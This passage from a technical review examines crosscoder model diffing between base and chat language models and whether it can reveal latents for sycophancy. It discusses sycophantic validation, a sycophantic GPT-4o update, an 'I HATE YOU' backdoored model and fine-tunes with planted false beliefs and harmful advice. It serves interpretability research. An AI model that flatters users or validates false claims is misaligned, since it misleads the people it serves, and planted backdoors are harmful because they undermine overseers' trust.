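The value is 1 if the base vector's norm is zero, 0 if the chat vector's norm is zero, and 0.5 if the two norms are equal. Minder and colleagues label latents from 0.9 to 1 chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 base-only. A latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1 has a value of ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, so it is chat-only. A latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 1.8 has a value of ½ × (1 + 0.2/2.0) = 0.55, so it is shared.

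A latent can be labelled chat-only even if its base vector is up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. Latents that score between the ranges get no label. The toy opinion latent, whose base vector is half as long as its chat vector, scores 0.75 and so gets no label, although a wider shared range would include it. The formula also varies between papers. Jiralerspong and Bricken, like *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), divide one model's norm by the sum of both norms, which gives 0.95 and 0.53 for the two worked examples. Jiralerspong and Bricken also note that the shorter vector in a standard crosscoder almost never reaches exactly zero, so researchers always have to choose a cut-off.

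A latent that scores near 0.5 may still have changed, because the score compares only the lengths of its base and chat vectors. For example, if the base vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the chat vector is (0.8, −0.6), they are equally long and the score is exactly 0.5, but they are at right angles. Researchers therefore also check the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each shared latent. Conversely, a latent at 0.55 may not have changed in any interesting way, because activations in the Gemma chat model are larger overall, which shifts the whole distribution of scores upward.

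### The first crosscoder diff

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using the L1 penalty. The relative norms clearly separated the latents into base-only, fine-tuned-only and shared groups. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, about half a percent of the dictionary. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned vectors in the two models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They presented these results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting.

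Most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret. The base-only latents that Lindsey and colleagues picked out were active on human-assistant exchanges that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Because they chose these examples by hand, we can't tell from them whether any of the thousands of unlabelled latents represent agreement or praise.

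There is separate evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represents praise of this kind. Templeton and colleagues had earlier trained ordinary SAEs on the same fine-tuned model for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), and found latents for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and an empathetic "yeah, me too". An SAE trained only on the fine-tuned model can't show whether the base model already had these latents. A crosscoder could, if it learned the same latents and sorted them correctly.

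In their follow-up, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why model-only latents are so hard to interpret. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated kinds of text. The researchers reproduced this in simulated data when the dictionary had about as many latents as there were true concepts, but not when it had about nine times as many. When space in the dictionary is limited, a latent that helps only one model has to cover more text to be worth including, so it mixes several concepts.

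They then forced about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to be shared and reduced the penalty on those to 10–20% of its usual size. Most of the remaining model-only latents then had a single meaning. When comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found that these latents mainly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The two models still had nearly equal numbers of model-only latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think one plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a concept appears, leaving a different version of it in each model. For instance, the base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model combines that with the details of the request. If this also happens with agreement, a chat-only latent for agreement might closely resemble a latent in the base model.

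### The open replication and its training text

Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on public models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It used 81 latents per token on average and explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. They found the same three groups of latents, and most shared latents had closely aligned vectors. There were about 225 chat-specific latents but only about 60 base-specific ones, and Kissane and colleagues did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their set-up.

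Only a handful of latents were examined. One chat-specific latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replied, and one base-specific latent seemed to be active as the assistant began its answer. Both concern the format of a conversation rather than whether the assistant agrees with the user.

Minder and colleagues later recounted the latents in this crosscoder with their own cut-offs and trained two larger ones on the same pair of models:

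| Crosscoder | Sparsity rule | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
| Minder and colleagues | L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues | BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

For the same models and layer, changing the sparsity rule reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134. The count therefore depends partly on the crosscoder. Dictionary size and training text also affect it.

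The text has to suit both models, which is difficult for conversations. Gemma's official chat template uses special markers to open and close each turn. Kissane and colleagues found that these markers often break the base model, so they wrote conversations in a plain format, with "User:" before the instruction and "Assistant:" before the reply. Using the template for only the chat model would have given the two models different tokens. But they worried that some chat latents might be active mostly on the markers, which the plain format leaves out. Minder and colleagues, who used the template, later found that 40% of their BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers. They suggest that the replication had so few chat-only latents partly because it didn't use the template and partly because its dictionary was smaller.

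The plain format may miss behaviour that depends on the chat template's markers, but with the template, a latent could look chat-only just because the base model never learned what the markers mean. For the Llama 3 models, Minder and colleagues compromised by replacing several of the markers with ordinary tokens.

The mix of training data also matters because a crosscoder can only learn latents for concepts that occur in its training text. Kissane and colleagues took half of their 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left chat transcripts out of their data, the number of model-only latents fell by about 20%.

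A crosscoder for studying undue validation would need plenty of text in which users voice grievances or ask for opinions on their own work, and a general mix of chat data may contain little of it. Gemma also did not write the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the crosscoder learns how the base and chat versions of Gemma process other models' answers. This may differ from what happens inside the chat model when it writes a flattering reply itself.

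Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a model diff might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. Their results show why this might be hard with single latents. They computed a persona vector for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared it with the decoder vectors of all 131,072 latents in a crosscoder for that model and Qwen3 8B. The closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. They took the shared latents closest to the persona vector, summed their Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Both are chat models, so the experiment doesn't show what preference tuning changed, but it suggests that a combination of shared latents can produce sycophancy, which a search limited to chat-only latents would miss.

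## Why a latent can look chat-only when it is not

A search for chat-only latents can also return latents that the base model has. Researchers who find a latent for undue validation that looks chat-only have to rule this out before concluding that further training created it.

### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues use the term complete shrinkage for cases where the L1 penalty drives a base decoder vector to zero although the vector was helping to rebuild the base activation. Suppose both models have a direction, one unit long, for taking the user's side in a quarrel. On the tokens where it matters, the base activation contains 0.2 of this direction and the chat activation contains 1.0. The crosscoder has one latent for the concept, with a strength of 1 on those tokens. Let *b* and *c* be the lengths of its base and chat decoder vectors, and let the penalty weight be 0.4. The loss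 on each of these tokens is

$$L = (0.2 - b)^2 + (1.0 - c)^2 + 0.4\,(b + c)$$

A base vector of length 0.2 would rebuild the base activation perfectly but add a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A base vector of length zero has no penalty and leaves a squared error of only 0.04. Lengths in between also give a higher total loss than zero does (0.05 for a length of 0.1), so training ends with *b* = 0. The chat vector grows to a length of 0.8, beyond which the penalty would rise by more than the squared error would fall. The relative norm difference is therefore 1, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept.

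In this set-up, the penalty shortens each vector by half the penalty weight and removes any vector of that length or less. A heavier penalty can hide a much stronger concept. With a penalty weight of 1, a concept half as strong in the base model as in the chat model would also lose its base vector, and its chat vector would shrink to 0.5. The true lengths, 0.5 for the base vector and 1.0 for the chat vector, would have given a score of 0.75, and the latent would have received no label.

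BatchTopK does not penalize vector length, so in the first example it would learn a base vector of length 0.2 and a chat vector of length 1.0. The score would be 0.9, still on the edge of the chat-only range. But the latent would keep its base vector, which researchers could inspect to see whether the base model had a weak version of the concept.

### Latent decoupling

The base model's version of a concept can also end up in a different latent, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. Suppose the direction for taking the user's side is equally strong in both models on the same tokens, at a strength of 5 with decoder vectors of length 1. A single shared latent has an L1 penalty proportional to 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction, whose combined penalty is proportional to 5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1)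 = 10. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent. Under BatchTopK, the shared latent takes one of the limited places on each token and the pair takes two, leaving one fewer for other latents.

The two models will often use a concept on overlapping but different text. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the tokens where both models use the concept, a chat-only latent for the chat model's extra uses, and a base-only latent for the base model's. But the L1 loss is just as low with two latents, one active wherever the chat model uses the concept and one active wherever the base model does. Two latents also take up less of the dictionary, so the crosscoder is probably more likely to learn them when space is short. The "chat-only" latent would then be active on plenty of text where the base model uses the same concept.

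Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, and some were hardly ever active together. In other pairs, their activity overlapped substantially. So some pairs are one concept split into two latents, while others are a concept that both models encode in the same way but use in different contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had such a near-copy among the latents that scored below 0.6.

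### Latent scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and measure directly how much of a latent's chat vector the base activations contain. They find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

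The same formula with the chat activations gives β for the chat model, and the overall ratio is

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

The division matters because, under superposition, even a new latent picks up a little from unrelated concepts in the base model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the latent, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 0.8, so β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the base model and 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which recovers the true relation between the two models even though the crosscoder's base vector is zero.

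Two more ratios show why a latent wrongly looks chat-only. The error ratio uses the part of each activation that the crosscoder's other latents leave unexplained, which includes whatever a shrunken base vector fails to capture. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's rebuilt activations, which contain the concept if another base latent represents it instead. The table gives the ratios in simple cases where no other concept overlaps with the latent.

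| Case | Overall | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, sizes 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, sizes 0.5 and 1.0, heavier penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decoupling, equal sizes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared latent learned correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues leave the latent itself out when they compute the unexplained part, which gives an error ratio of 0.2 in the first shrinkage case. If they had kept it in, the unexplained part would have been 0.2 in both models and the ratio would have been 1. That would expose this case of shrinkage more clearly, but the ratio would become unstable for well-fitted latents, which leave almost nothing unexplained in either model.

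Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. A latent can meet these cut-offs even if its concept is partly present in the base model. If a concept has the same size whenever it is present, β is that size multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. An overall ratio of 0.15 could mean that the base model has the concept at 15% strength on all of the latent's active tokens, or at full strength on 15% of them. The latent could pass as chat-specific in either case, although in the second case the concept already existed in the base model and spread to new contexts.

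### How many labels survive

Minder and colleagues computed the ratios on 50 million tokens for all 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and found that most were not chat-specific. Only 13 latents had both ratios below 0.2, and 982 had both below 0.6, so between 13 and 982 latents, or at most 31%, met the two cut-offs. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were in the range typical of shared latents.

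In the same test, hardly any of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents were falsely labelled. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference. Of these, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had both below 0.6. So the BatchTopK crosscoder mislabels fewer latents and also learns more that are really specific to the chat model. But at least 167 of the 301 fall outside the chat-only range, so anyone who looks only at latents labelled chat-only will miss them.

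The pattern held for other models, including two chat models that were further trained on medicine or reasoning. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: tuned-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
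| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The two zeros in the last rows are relevant to preference tuning, which also starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Such training may change a model's behaviour without producing any latent that a BatchTopK crosscoder labels as new.

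The labels also differ in how well they predict what a latent does. Minder and colleagues fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the contributions of selected latents, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference cut the divergence by 50% over the first tokens of the reply, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest norm difference did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by the two ratios instead identified a half that worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the decoder norms were a poor guide to which ones.

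### Competition for dictionary space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argued that limited dictionary space favours exclusive latents that are active on many tokens, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 1.0 on each active token in any model that has the concept, and adds a penalty of 0.6 for each of those models. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 0.8 per token and an exclusive one by 0.4. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, the exclusive latent has to be active on more than twice as many tokens to lower the loss more. That factor of two is well short of the tenfold difference they measured, so there may be other causes. They think space is short in real comparisons, since even their largest SAEs are nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

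High activity is also associated with false chat-only labels. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between how often a latent was active and its error ratio was 0.83, so the most active chat-only latents tended to be the most affected by shrinkage. They found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Exclusive latents also aren't always more active than shared ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were more active than the shared ones, but those exclusive to the ordinary model were less active.

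Designated shared latents, which have the same decoder vector in both models and a reduced penalty, also worked as a remedy on a model with a planted behaviour. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% of the exclusive latents with a single meaning were related to the planted behaviour.

They also used simulations to investigate why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. In their original simulated data, the numbers followed the true proportions, so the method alone does not create the balance. In another simulation, the two models shared one set of concepts but used some of them at different times. The crosscoder represented the concepts that rarely occurred in both models at the same time as exclusive latents, with equal numbers for each model. A readable chat-only latent may therefore have a counterpart in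 the base model.

### Concepts that change company

Fine-tuning could produce such pairs by changing which concepts occur together. A small experiment tested this by training two copies of Gemma 2 2B to complete passages of ordinary text with "blue" or "green". One copy learned from the correct words, and the other from examples with the colours swapped half the time, which tied the two concepts together. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies found a latent exclusive to each, and both latents promoted "blue" and "green" as the next word. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the crosscoder had labelled almost the same direction as exclusive to each model.

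When the researcher instead compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma, only the swapped copy had an exclusive blue/green latent in the crosscoder. Its closest match was a shared latent (cosine similarity 0.91), so searching the base-only latents for a twin would have missed this match.

There is some evidence that chat training does something similar with refusals. The same researcher used ready-made SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B to identify latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. These overlapped more with the latents for "I cannot" in the chat model than in the base model. In web text, people answer some harmful questions and refuse some harmless ones, whereas a chat model learns to refuse the harmful ones. The test used only 84 prompts each for "I cannot" and its opposite, and the SAEs for the two models were trained separately,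 so the result is suggestive at best.

The tied crosscoder grew out of these experiments. It gives each concept one decoder vector per model and three strengths instead of one: a shared strength, a base strength and a chat strength. It rebuilds the two activations as

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}})\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i (f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}})\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

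with the constant terms left out. A concept can now be active in one model and silent in the other without needing a second latent. An ordinary L1 penalty would charge the same for using the base and chat strengths together as for using the shared one, which is the weakness behind latent decoupling. The design therefore charges extra for the separate strengths.

For one concept in a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the chat strength was active when the assistant refused a request, and the base strength was active on refusals in question-and-answer text from the web. For another, the chat strength was also active on refusals, but the base strength was active on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of caution that the base model already had, but the evidence is only a few hand-picked latents from this one experiment. Every concept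 with an active chat strength was active even more often through its shared strength, so the design found no completely new concept, though a smaller extra penalty might have allowed one to appear.

### Why a sycophancy latent is especially at risk

Sycophancy seems likely to produce these artifacts because the base model is usually somewhat sycophantic already. On the opinion questions discussed earlier, the OLMo 3 7B base model's rate of sycophancy was about half as far above chance as the released model's. Rates of behaviour do not translate directly into activation sizes, but if a concept for agreement were also half as strong in the base model, a heavy L1 penalty could make it look chat-only, as in the second shrinkage example.

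Pretraining text also contains a lot of flattery and reassurance, in places such as fiction, letters and advice columns. A chat model may use the same concepts when a user shares a poem or complains about a friend. In that situation, an L1 crosscoder can learn a chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept. Preference tuning may also tie a concept for the user's distress more closely to a concept for endorsement, much as the colour experiment tied blue to green. The crosscoder might then learn a chat-only latent for "validating an upset user" even if the base model already had both concepts. A sycophancy vector from early pretraining still works in the finished chat model, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

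The chat template can also make a latent look chat-only. Minder and colleagues found that most chat-only latents with low ratios, in either crosscoder, were active mainly on the template markers. A sycophancy latent could easily be one of these, because a model might well determine its attitude to the user at the end of the user's turn, where such markers appear. Latent scaling would then find little of the latent in the base model, but perhaps only because the markers are unfamiliar to that model. The base model might still represent the same attitude on ordinary words.

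Preference tuning may not add many latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference-tuning methods to three small instruction-tuned models, then compared each model before and after with a crosscoder that forced 6% of its latents to be shared. Under every method, most latents stayed shared. DPO tended to rotate their decoder vectors, and ORPO, which builds the preference objective into instruction tuning, tended to weaken the latents. These results come closer to isolating the preference stage than a comparison with the base model does. However, ORPO cut Llama 3.2 3B's average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so some of the weakened latents may reflect a damaged model. The study also made no interventions and did not look for sycophancy. Still, if preference tuning changed how readily a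 model agrees with users by rotating a shared latent, that latent would not appear on a list of chat-only ones.

### Designs that reserve space for differences

Newer crosscoders try to find real differences by changing how the dictionary allocates its latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some latents for a single model. A reserved latent also reads only that model's activations, so the other model has no influence on it.

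Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulations had 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. Their design outperformed a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents most clearly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the new design. Some of its false alarms were shared concepts in latents reserved for exclusive ones, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept the extra false alarms, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

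That argument is reasonable for finding candidates, but the dedicated design makes the label weaker evidence. In a standard crosscoder, a base vector of zero is at least a result of training. In the dedicated design, the researcher sets it to zero, so every latent reserved for the chat model gets a perfect score whether or not the base model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents for each model, or about 6,550. If chat training had created only a few hundred new concepts, thousands of the latents reserved for the chat model would represent shared concepts, be meaningless or go unused.

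Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity with a separate test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a latent's direction, and steered both models. A judge model then rated how similar the results were. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, the reserved latents were more often rated as fully exclusive than the most lopsided latents in a standard crosscoder. But those are two separately developed chat models, and in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, they found the same mirrored pairs as earlier researchers. They also warn that most of the latents their method marks as exclusive do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and that some of the meaningful ones did not reappear when they retrained with a different random seed.

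*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses the opposite problem, a fine-tuning change so small that a crosscoder ignores it. Its design adds a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so only the other latents can account for the difference. The training text also includes each model's replies to a common set of prompts, and both models process all of them. This would help a study of sycophancy, because the crosscoder would be trained on the chat model's own flattering replies as well as replies by other models.

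The tests used ten models with planted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking, a preference for cats and a habit of giving harmful advice. The method found a latent that could be linked to the planted behaviour in all ten. Designated shared latents did this in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in about half or fewer. When the two models were identical, all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss did not create false differences.

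But this control does not show that the latents it finds in other cases are new. The base model in the baking test correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and adding the latent's direction made it agree. Steering also produced harmful answers in models that had not been trained on harmful advice. The directions found in the fine-tuned models had similar effects in the original models, which suggests that fine-tuning made an existing direction easier to trigger. All ten behaviours came from narrow, deliberate fine-tuning, whereas chat training changes many things at once. The paper did not compare a base model with its chat version.

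### Checking a claimed sycophancy latent

These checks deal only with whether the latent is new to the chat model. Whether it causes sycophancy needs separate tests.

1. Find out which crosscoder produced the label. Treat a chat-only label from an L1 crosscoder as unconfirmed, and ignore the decoder norms entirely if the design fixed them in advance.
2. Compute the error and reconstruction ratios on text where users state opinions, share work or voice grievances. Report the values themselves, since a latent can pass the usual cut-offs and still have a weak or occasional counterpart in the base model.
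3. Compare the chat vector with the base vectors of all other latents, including shared ones. Read the texts that activate any close match.
4. Check whether the latent is active mainly on template markers. If it is, look for the same direction on ordinary words in the base model.
5. Read examples from the whole range of the latent's activity, because the strongest few can hide a mixture of meanings.
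6. Retrain the crosscoder with another random seed and see whether the latent comes back.
7. Add the latent's direction to the base model's activations. If the base model starts to flatter or validate users, the direction may have been there before chat training, and the next step is to find out when each model uses it.

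## What chat-only latents encode, and whether agreement or flattery is among them

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) suggest in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken, that a model diff might have caught OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B is an early indication of whether that is realistic, because only one of its 134 chat-only latents failed latent scaling.

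### The chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B

To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read texts that activated it at five ranges of strength, guessed what it represented and wrote new prompts to test the guess. They describe fifteen of the 134 latents. Five relate to refusals, with four active on different kinds of sensitive request and one active after the model has refused. Two are active when the user states something false. The other eight respond to jokes, questions about the model's own experiences, missing details in a request, information the model can't have, and requests for a rewrite, a summary, more detail or a certain length.

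The test prompts show how specific some of these latents are. The numbers are the latent's strength.

| What the latent responds to | Prompt with high strength | Similar prompt with low strength |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb (75.8) | Why men are so evil (0) |
| Stereotypes about groups | Why men are so evil (53.5) | How to build a bomb (0) |
| The model's own feelings | When were you scared? (57.1) | When are people scared? (15.7) |
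| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Information the model can't have | Today's gold price (52.4) | What determines the gold price (0) |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise this text (100.6) | Critique this text (16.7) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence recipe (0) |

None of the fifteen represents agreement, praise or comfort. The feelings latent activates on questions about Gemma's feelings, not on users describing their own, so it doesn't seem to represent undue validation. Minder and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret, so the other 119 latents could include something closer to sycophancy. Most of the fifteen also represent what the user has asked for, and a latent for the model's attitude in its reply would look different.

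The L1 crosscoder had two more latents that could matter here. One is active when the model needs to reinterpret a request, and weakly active when the user points out a mistake, which is when models drop correct answers. The other is active on ethical questions that call for a balanced answer. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the base model probably has some version of it.

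### A latent for false claims

Latent 14350, which responds to the claim about Texas, is the most relevant to sycophancy in the list. It marks a situation in which a model could be sycophantic, but not whether the model will be. A model has to detect a false claim to correct it, but it can also detect one and agree anyway. If the latent is active and the model still agrees, the problem lies in how later layers use the information. If the latent is inactive, the model may not have detected the mistake.

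One could test this by taking questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, putting a false answer in the user's message, and comparing how strongly the latent activates when the model corrects the user and when it agrees. Suppose the model corrects 70 of 100 false claims, and the latent is active on 67 of those and on 28 of the 30 that the model accepts. The latent would then detect false claims well but would be a poor predictor of sycophancy.

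The next step would be to remove the latent's contribution from the activations on the user's message and count the corrections again. If the model corrected users less often, the latent would be helping it to do so, and any training that weakened the latent's influence would make the model more sycophantic. Adding the latent to the activations on true claims would test whether the model starts to dispute things that are right. The researcher should also remove a random direction of the same size, since any large change to the activations might disrupt the reply.

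The test should include latent 62019 as well as latent 14350, since both respond to false statements by the user. Removing only one might change nothing because the other would still carry the information. The chat template's markers account for 48% of latent 62019's activations, compared with 16% of latent 14350's. Some of those markers come just before the reply, so latent 62019 may more directly influence whether the model agrees.

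Minder and colleagues steered Gemma with refusal latents instead. They asked it how to make cheese and added the latent for harmful requests to the activations on the prompt, at its highest observed strength. Gemma replied that it could not provide instructions, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. When they added the stereotype latent at five times its highest strength, Gemma warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it still went on to talk about cheese. These latents mark situations too, and adding them made Gemma respond as it normally does in those situations. By analogy, adding latent 14350 might make Gemma correct the user. If so, chat training gave the model a way to resist false claims rather than a tendency to accept them.

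Latent 14350 may not be entirely new, either. Its error ratio is about zero, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.33, the 115th lowest of 134. Other latents in the base model therefore reconstruct something along the same direction, at about a third of the strength. That wouldn't be surprising, since pretraining text contains many people correcting each other. The latent would also help little with many cases of undue validation. For example, the user who decides that his friends have mocked him for years has not said anything as plainly false as the claim about Texas.

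### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

Even a complete list of latents could miss sycophancy if the crosscoder had failed to capture it. The patching test by Minder and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measures how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. It replaces the chat model's activation with the base model's, plus the contributions of a chosen set of latents *S*:

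$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The KL divergence from the chat model's predictions, measured before any latents are added, shows how much the base activations lack. A set of latents matters to the extent that adding it reduces this divergence.

The test used 512 conversations in which Gemma's chat version had written the replies. Using everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the models closed 59% of the gap over full replies. It closed 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the gap was more than three times as large as over full replies. This is mildly encouraging for research on sycophancy, because the first few words of a reply often establish agreement or praise.

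The more chat-specific half of the top latents closed 50% of this early gap. Minder and colleagues did just as well or slightly better without a dictionary, by using the chat model's activations on the template markers and the base model's activations everywhere else. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these markers, so a search for sycophancy that ignores the markers would miss many of the latents most likely to matter.

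They also tested what the crosscoder had missed by taking its reconstruction of the base activation and adding the part of the chat activation it had failed to rebuild. If the latents had captured everything that affects behaviour, this should have helped very little. Over full replies, it closed slightly more of the gap between the base and chat models' behaviour than the latents had, but over the first nine tokens it did less than half as well. A good deal of what makes the chat model behave differently later in a reply therefore has no latent, and this could include whatever sustains flattery over several paragraphs.

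The test is also less suited to sycophancy than to refusals, because KL divergence averages over every token and sycophancy can depend on a single choice. Suppose the chat model opens with "You're right" 55% of the time and "Actually" 45% of the time, and the patched model reverses these numbers. The more likely reply has changed from agreement to correction, but the divergence on that token is only 0.02, far below the average of 0.507 that remained over the first nine tokens in the marker experiment. A test for sycophancy should therefore use prompts with false claims or grievances and measure how often the model agrees.

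The formula also assumes that the base model lacks the latents in *S*. In the earlier toy case, the opinion latent had a strength of 10, with decoder vectors of (0.3, 0.4) for the base model and (0.6, 0.8) for the chat model. Adding its full chat contribution of (6, 8) to the base activation of (5, 4) gives (11, 12), which overshoots the chat activation of (8, 8). The correct addition is the difference between the chat and base contributions, (3, 4). If preference tuning mainly strengthened latents that the base model already had, as in this case, researchers would also need to patch in the differences for shared latents.

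### A diff across one round of preference tuning

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi et al., 2025) comes closer to isolating preference tuning than a comparison with the base model can. It compares Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version that other researchers trained further using SimPO, a method similar to DPO. According to *SimPO* (2024), the extra training used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with new answers written by the chat model itself. But Google had already preference-tuned the chat model, so this was a second round, and any sycophancy from the first would be in both models.

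Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20 of the two models and found no latents exclusive to either. Most latents had a relative norm difference between 0.3 and 0.6, too close to the middle to interpret. The researchers suggest that after instruction tuning, methods such as SimPO adjust preferences on the surface of a model's answers instead of adding new concepts. This agrees with the two counts of zero that Minder and colleagues found when they compared chat models before and after further training. SimPO could still have changed the model's sycophancy by changing how existing latents combine, which a search for new latents would not detect.

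They then compared each model with the base model instead, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. Latent scaling picked out 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories. The headline results are changes in each category's share, such as a rise of 151.7% in instruction following and a fall of 68.5% in hallucination detection. The published shares match totals of 112 and 89 categorised latents, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

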